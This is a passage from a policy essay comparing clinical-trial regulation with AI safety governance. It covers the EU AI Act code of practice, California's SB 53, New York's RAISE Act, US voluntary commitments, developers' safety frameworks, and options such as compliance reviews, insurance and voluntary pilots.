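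Companies can sometimes persuade regulators to approve a drug despite disputed evidence. In 2019, Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed a larger set of data and announced that one of them had succeeded. The FDA's outside advisers overwhelmingly rejected this argument. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021, on the grounds that the drug cleared a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although this wasn't the primary endpoint of either trial. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

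Where approval isn't at stake, compliance is much worse. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time of the study the government hadn't fined anyone.

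In Europe, companies reported trial results much more often than universities did. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found results for 68% of the commercial trials whose results were due and 11% of the non-commercial ones. Companies may just have more staff to do the paperwork. But a drug company will also need the regulator's approval for its next drug, while a university researcher may never deal with the regulator again.

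### What the law asks of AI developers

No AI developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model in the United States or Europe. As of December 2026, the laws mostly require developers to write down their own rules, follow them and report on what they did.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. As Stelling and colleagues note, they can show compliance by signing a code of practice, whose safety chapter requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Each company must define measurable tiers of risk in its framework, state which are acceptable, and explain any later changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

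The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few qualified evaluators. The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model and its tests, but the public may get only a summary. EU whistleblower law protects staff who report breaches of the Act.

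From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. This power is the closest AI equivalent to the FDA's, but it applies after release, when the developer already has customers who would complain.

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing its thresholds, how it assesses them and how it uses third parties. With each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by saying that none were. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and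 a justification within 30 days. It can therefore change a threshold after seeing a model's score, as long as it meets that deadline.

The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep the framework vague. A violation is clear if the company promised to hold back any model that solves seven of 40 test networks, but not if it promised only to consider the evidence carefully. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law counts as large.

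SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception is sensible, because otherwise developers could be taken to court for any honest mistake. But motivated reasoning usually happens in good faith, and a result near a threshold often supports several reasonable conclusions. The law can therefore do very little about a developer that sincerely prefers the more convenient conclusion, although it can punish one that lies about a score.

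SB 53 gives narrow protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It bans retaliation against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Outside evaluators aren't among the people employees can safely report to, so this part of the law does little for someone in Korbak's position. It also doesn't obviously help an engineer who thinks her colleagues read a score too generously but can't point to a specific danger.

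New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

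Both states considered compulsory audits and dropped them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original law would have required one every year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the very young profession of AI auditing time to grow.

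The federal government relies on voluntary measures. In an executive order in June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to need special attention. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. By 10 September, the White House hadn't published the testing framework it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't confirm whether the government fixes its thresholds in advance.

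On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are hiring auditors three years earlier than California's draft would have required, which is good if the auditors are competent and have something definite to audit.

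| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Thresholds fixed in advance | Independent evaluators | Disclosure of methods | Protection for staff who object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | In force for signatories | Required, but the company chooses them | Required, with exceptions | To the regulator, with at most a summary for the public | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company must describe them but can change them | Not required | Public summaries | Yes, for risk staff |
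| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | Not required | Public summaries | No |
| US executive order and White House accord | Voluntary | Not required | Promised in the accord | Not required | Not required |

A stronger federal law is possible. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, so if Congress kept that provision and weakened the rest, developers could end up with fewer obligations than they have now.

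Government testers can be biased too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office. A government may prefer reassuring results if it wants its country's companies to outcompete foreign rivals, or alarming results if it is in a dispute with the developer.

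### What developers have promised

The companies' policies require less outside review than their announcements might suggest. Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In 2025, Anthropic had also committed to commissioning outside checks on whether it was following its policy, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

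In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if it decided a release warranted deeper testing and if suitable testers were available. It also committed to outside security audits. The embedded assessments it announced in November go much further in practice, but each depends on a separate agreement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company decide when to involve outsiders, and doesn't commit it to an independent evaluation of any particular model.

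Stelling and colleagues found the same discretion across the industry. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most developers could still improve a lot by promising only what a competitor has already promised. A company that adopted the best of its peers' practices on each point would score 54%, three times the median.

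### Is medicine the wrong model?

Most of the objections to copying medicine start from a real difference between drugs and AI models.

A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model every week. Repeating every test after each small update would be unreasonable. But medical regulators already deal with products that change, including software. An American maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists the changes it may make later and the tests each new version must pass. An AI developer could similarly list the changes that don't need new tests, such as a new interface, and those that do, such as more training or better tools. SB 53 already requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial.

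Speed is a more awkward problem, because AI companies release models much faster than anyone can run a typical trial. But much of a trial's time goes on recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them, and an automated test has neither delay. Writing down a threshold and a scoring rule takes a few days, and shuffling transcripts before grading takes less. Large uplift trials are slow, but flu vaccines offer a partial precedent for not repeating them with every release. Manufacturers update the vaccines every year without a new trial of whether they prevent flu, because regulators accept quicker evidence about a product they know well. That works because each year's vaccine is very similar to the last, whereas a new AI model may not closely resemble its predecessor.

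The objection about rare catastrophes is stronger. Nobody can run a trial in which one model in a thousand causes a disaster. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. In 1999, the maker of a rotavirus vaccine withdrew it because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000, too few for the original trials to detect reliably. The makers of the next two vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. AI developers can also run more tests, but a rare event may depend on circumstances that no tester has thought of. Medicine relies heavily on reports of harm after approval, which works badly if the first harm reported could be a catastrophe.

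Medicine also has rules for cases where a human trial would be unethical. Researchers can't infect people with anthrax to test a treatment, so the FDA can approve one based on animal studies and evidence that the results should carry over to people. AI developers already use proxies for the same reason. Fixing the endpoint in advance and blinding the graders can make a developer's interpretation of the proxy fairer, but neither shows that the proxy resembles the real danger. Someone still has to argue that it does, and critics should be able to challenge that argument.

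Publishing test details could help attackers, or help developers train their models to pass. This is a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but a weak reason to withhold them from everyone. The FDA, for example, sees a lot of data that the public never does. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

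Finally, a developer that follows the rules may lose to one that doesn't. This is a serious objection to relying on conscience and the best argument for a law that applies to everyone. Drug companies don't lose much by running honest trials, because their rivals have to run them too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law covers frontier developers that make their models available in the state. A company therefore can't escape the law just by being based elsewhere. But no state can easily control a model that anyone can download from abroad, and an expensive rule might push some users towards such models.

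The size of this disadvantage depends on the safeguard. A company loses almost no time by blinding its graders, but it could lose its market by waiting a year for an uplift trial. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together while each truthfully claims to be no worse than the others.

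Advocates of an "FDA for AI" tend to underrate a regulator's incentive to be too cautious. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, people blame the agency, but hardly anyone notices the patients who died while waiting for a good drug. A regulator for AI would have the same bias, and might keep a useful model off the market on evidence that wouldn't convince a neutral judge. It should have to fix its thresholds in advance, for the same reason the companies should.

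### Four routes to adoption

| Route | Cost | What it could enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | From low, for filing a plan, to very high, for licensing every model | Any of the safeguards, including access to raw results | Slow to write, and useless without enforcement |
| Compliance reviews | Moderate, mostly fees and staff time | That a company kept its own promises | The promises may be weak |
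| Insurance and customers' demands | Low for governments, higher for developers | Conditions in a contract, such as a security standard | Insurers and customers bear little of the cost of a catastrophe |
| Voluntary pilots | Low | Only what the company has agreed to | The company can choose not to repeat them |

As a first step short of licensing, a state could require developers to file their thresholds, scoring rules and elicitation plans before testing, and to publish them with the results. California already has most of what this would need. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send its Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. A plan filed the same way would be dated, so a developer couldn't change it unnoticed after a bad score. This would cost very little, although someone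 in the office would have to compare the plans with the results, or California would repeat the mistake of ClinicalTrials.gov.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly want California to build up its evaluation capacity. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which is a fair defence of starting modestly. The contributors' careers show how few experts there are. By the time the report came out, one author had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser had gone to OpenAI.

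In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, but doesn't assess whether the framework is any good. Homewood and colleagues describe very different versions. In the most limited version, a large accounting firm reads the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to change anything. In the fullest version, accountants and specialists examine the company's technical systems every year, the public gets a summary, and the company delays some decisions until it complies in key areas. In either case, the company could probably say it had hired an external auditor.

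Such reviews still help, because staff may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't told their managers, and competitors get some evidence that they aren't the only ones following their rules. The drawbacks include fees, demands on managers' time and the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though only some of those parties would have been auditors. Reviews would be most useful for the safeguards in a fixed plan, because a reviewer can easily check whether the company tested the right version, used the promised number of attempts and applied the same closing date to every result.

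Insurers and customers could push developers to adopt these safeguards without waiting for legislation. Banks and cloud companies routinely have outsiders check their security, and Anthropic already holds a certificate for a recognised security standard. A bank or hospital could also refuse to buy a model unless the developer had registered its safety tests in advance. But customers mainly worry about harm to themselves, such as leaked data, and may care much less about whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

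Insurance has a similar limit. Suppose an AI company has $2 billion of cover and its model causes $500 billion of damage. The insurer loses $2 billion, the company goes bankrupt, and other people bear nearly all the rest. The insurer has a reason to demand precautions against a $2 billion accident, but little extra reason to worry about a $500 billion one. It also has no good record of past catastrophes to base prices on. Insurance would probably do more to reduce common failures, such as faulty code that takes down a customer's systems.

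Voluntary pilots are the quickest route, but also the easiest for a company to abandon if it dislikes the results. Legislators can still learn from them which rules are practical. If Apollo and OpenAI publish exactly what they agreed and where they disagreed, the next contract could define the scope properly, and a law could later copy that definition. Similarly, medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials two years before Congress required many trials to be registered.
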